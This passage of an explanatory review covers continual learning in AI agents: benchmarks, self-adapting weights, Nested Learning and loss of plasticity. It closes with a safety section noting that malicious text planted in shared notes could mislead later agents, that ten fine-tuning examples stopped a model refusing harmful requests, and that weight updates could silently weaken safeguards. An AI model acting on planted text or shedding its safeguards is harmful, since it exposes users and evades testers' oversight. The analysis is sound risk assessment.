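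Measuring such learning is difficult partly because it requires tasks that agents can learn from. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) designed series of tasks in which the solution to an early task can be reused in a later one, and compared them with ordinary series, where it may not be reusable. The controlled series distinguished good memory designs from bad ones more clearly. On ordinary series and on tasks held back for testing, memory often helped little and sometimes made agents worse. *ContinualSkillBench* reports more encouraging results, with agents generally doing better when they work through its connected tasks in order, though the size of the improvement varies greatly by model and subject.

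*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tested newer models on 120 professional tasks, each with five levels. An agent has to pass one level to reach the next, and later levels build on earlier ones. Claude Opus 5, the best model, cleared 47.7% of the levels and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. The exam did not compare these scores with those from a fresh start, so they combine learning with general ability. Opus 5's results are close to those expected from a system with a constant 75% chance of passing each level, which would clear about 46% of the levels and complete about 24% of the tasks. If the later levels are harder, though, a constant pass rate could reflect some learning.

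*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared five agents with and without their files and history from earlier tasks, on machine learning research tasks limited to 30 minutes each. All five found good solutions sooner with that experience. A quarter of the way through the time limit, it gave them an average lead of 24 points out of 100, but by the deadline the lead was 1.2 points. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished with clearly better solutions, by 7.6 points, while the other four finished within a point of their results without experience. Most comparisons used a single pair of runs, and no series had more than five tasks, so the study shows a head start on a familiar type of problem but leaves open what months of experience would do.

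The clearest evidence on whether models improve over time comes from Earthborne Rangers, a board game obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised how to play it well. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported in July that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about the same after many games as at the start. They kept returning to a few similar decks of cards and managed the game's main hazard badly throughout.

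Later that month, Epoch AI began comparing each model's best score from two games after eight practice games with its best score from two games without practice. At first, models scored about the same or worse after practice. By October, Claude Opus 5.5's score was five objectives higher, out of 21, after practice in one setting, and other leading models had gained two or three. Epoch AI attributes these gains to better note-taking. An outside audit of the July version had found that agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them.

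### Changing the weights in use

Some researchers have tried to do what Hassabis described. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues had a model write its own training material. Given a passage, the model wrote down its implications and then trained on them with LoRA. Reinforcement learning rewarded the versions that led to the best answers to questions about the passage when the model could no longer see it. For a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, accuracy on these questions rose from 32.7% to 47.0%, compared with only 33.5% after training on the passage alone.

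Zweiger and colleagues' method teaches a model new facts efficiently but does not protect the old ones. When they applied updates one after another, accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined, though the model did not collapse. They did not add replay or any other specific defence against forgetting, so the decline does not show the limit of what the approach could do.

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues at Google, 2025) treats a network as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. One part might update every 10 tokens and another every 5,000. The fast part can follow the current text while the slow part keeps what has proved useful for longer. McClelland and colleagues proposed a similar division between the hippocampus and neocortex. A test network called Hope, with up to 1.3 billion weights, did better than comparable networks at predicting text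 and at finding facts in long passages. Those results mostly concern what a network can take in from one long text, so they are weaker evidence that it could keep many skills through months of use.

A deployed agent also has less to learn from than a model in training. In *CLaaS*, a paper on a system meant to let agents improve while in use, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent meets each real situation only once and cannot reset it to try again. It therefore cannot make the many attempts at each question that reinforcement learning usually relies on.

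### When a network stops being able to learn

A network that trains for long enough can also lose plasticity, meaning that it gets worse at learning new things. This is a different problem from forgetting, and solving one does not solve the other. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues demonstrated it in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, published in Nature in 2024. They trained a network on thousands of tasks in turn, each requiring it to tell two kinds of object apart in small photographs. Although the tasks did not get harder, accuracy on the current task fell from about 89% early on to about 77% by the 2,000th task, roughly what a simple linear classifier achieves.

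In another experiment, the network learned 100 kinds of object, starting with five and adding five at a time. It kept training on all the earlier kinds, so forgetting was not the problem, but it still ended about 5 percentage points less accurate than a network trained from scratch on all the data.

As the network becomes less able to learn, some weights grow very large, the units' activity becomes less varied, and many units stop responding to any input. With the usual activation function, a unit that has stopped responding has a gradient of zero, so ordinary training cannot make it respond again. A new network's random weights give it a wide variety of units to build on, but training uses up this variety and never replaces it.

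Continual backpropagation replaces it a little at a time. It keeps a running score for each unit:

new score = 0.99 · old score + 0.01 · |activity| · (sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights)

A unit with a low score contributes little to the next layer. Every so often, the method gives one of the lowest-scoring units new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the change does not immediately affect the network's answers. It then protects the new unit from replacement for a while. Networks trained this way kept learning well through thousands of tasks.

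These experiments are good evidence that loss of plasticity can be fixed in small networks, but Sutton's remark was about forgetting. The photograph tests measured how well the network learned the current task, not whether it could still do the old ones. The scoring rule could even make forgetting worse. If a unit is inactive for 1,000 updates because the current task doesn't use it, its score falls to about 0.004% of its earlier value, which makes it an obvious candidate for replacement. An agent that learns for years would need to protect old skills and also keep a supply of fresh units, and when the number of units is fixed, protecting more of them leaves fewer to replace.

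### Fixed weights and risk

Fixed weights have advantages for safety. Testers can examine the same weights that people will use, and if something goes wrong later, investigators can run the same model again. The weights cannot gain a dangerous skill through use after release. What an agent learns in a conversation is lost when the conversation ends unless it is saved, usually as text, which people can read and delete.

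But the weights are only part of the system that people use. Testing the *MUSE* agent without its notes would have underestimated its success rate on those programming problems by 18 points, and a similar gap is possible for dangerous skills. Epoch AI wrote in July that a system able to learn new tasks could gain dangerous capabilities after release, which would make testing beforehand harder. By October, Epoch AI's own results had made this concern more concrete.

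Saved experience can spread errors as well as skill. Qin and colleagues saw agents apply an earlier lesson where it did not hold, and warn that a wrong assumption left in a workspace could affect many later tasks. Malicious text that an outsider planted during one task could do the same, although they did not test such attacks. If many agents share the same notes and tools, one agent's discovery or mistake could reach all of them without any change to the weights. Such sharing is a limited form of the pooling that Patel expects from models that truly learn on the job.

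Updating a model's weights during use would add the risk that it drifts from the version testers examined. Even a little training can change a model's behavior greatly. Ten examples were enough to stop Zheng and colleagues' chat model from refusing harmful requests. Weight changes are also much harder to read than notes. If each customer's copy learned separately, testers would have no single version to examine.

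If each update independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of weakening a safeguard without anyone noticing, the chance of this happening at least once in a year would be about 1.2% with monthly updates and about 31% with daily updates. This comparison overstates the risk of daily updates if each one is smaller and therefore safer, and frequent training could repair faults as well as introduce them. Developers could also run automatic tests before each update and keep an older version to return to. How well this worked would depend on how quickly the tests could find a problem, since the next version might be only a day away.
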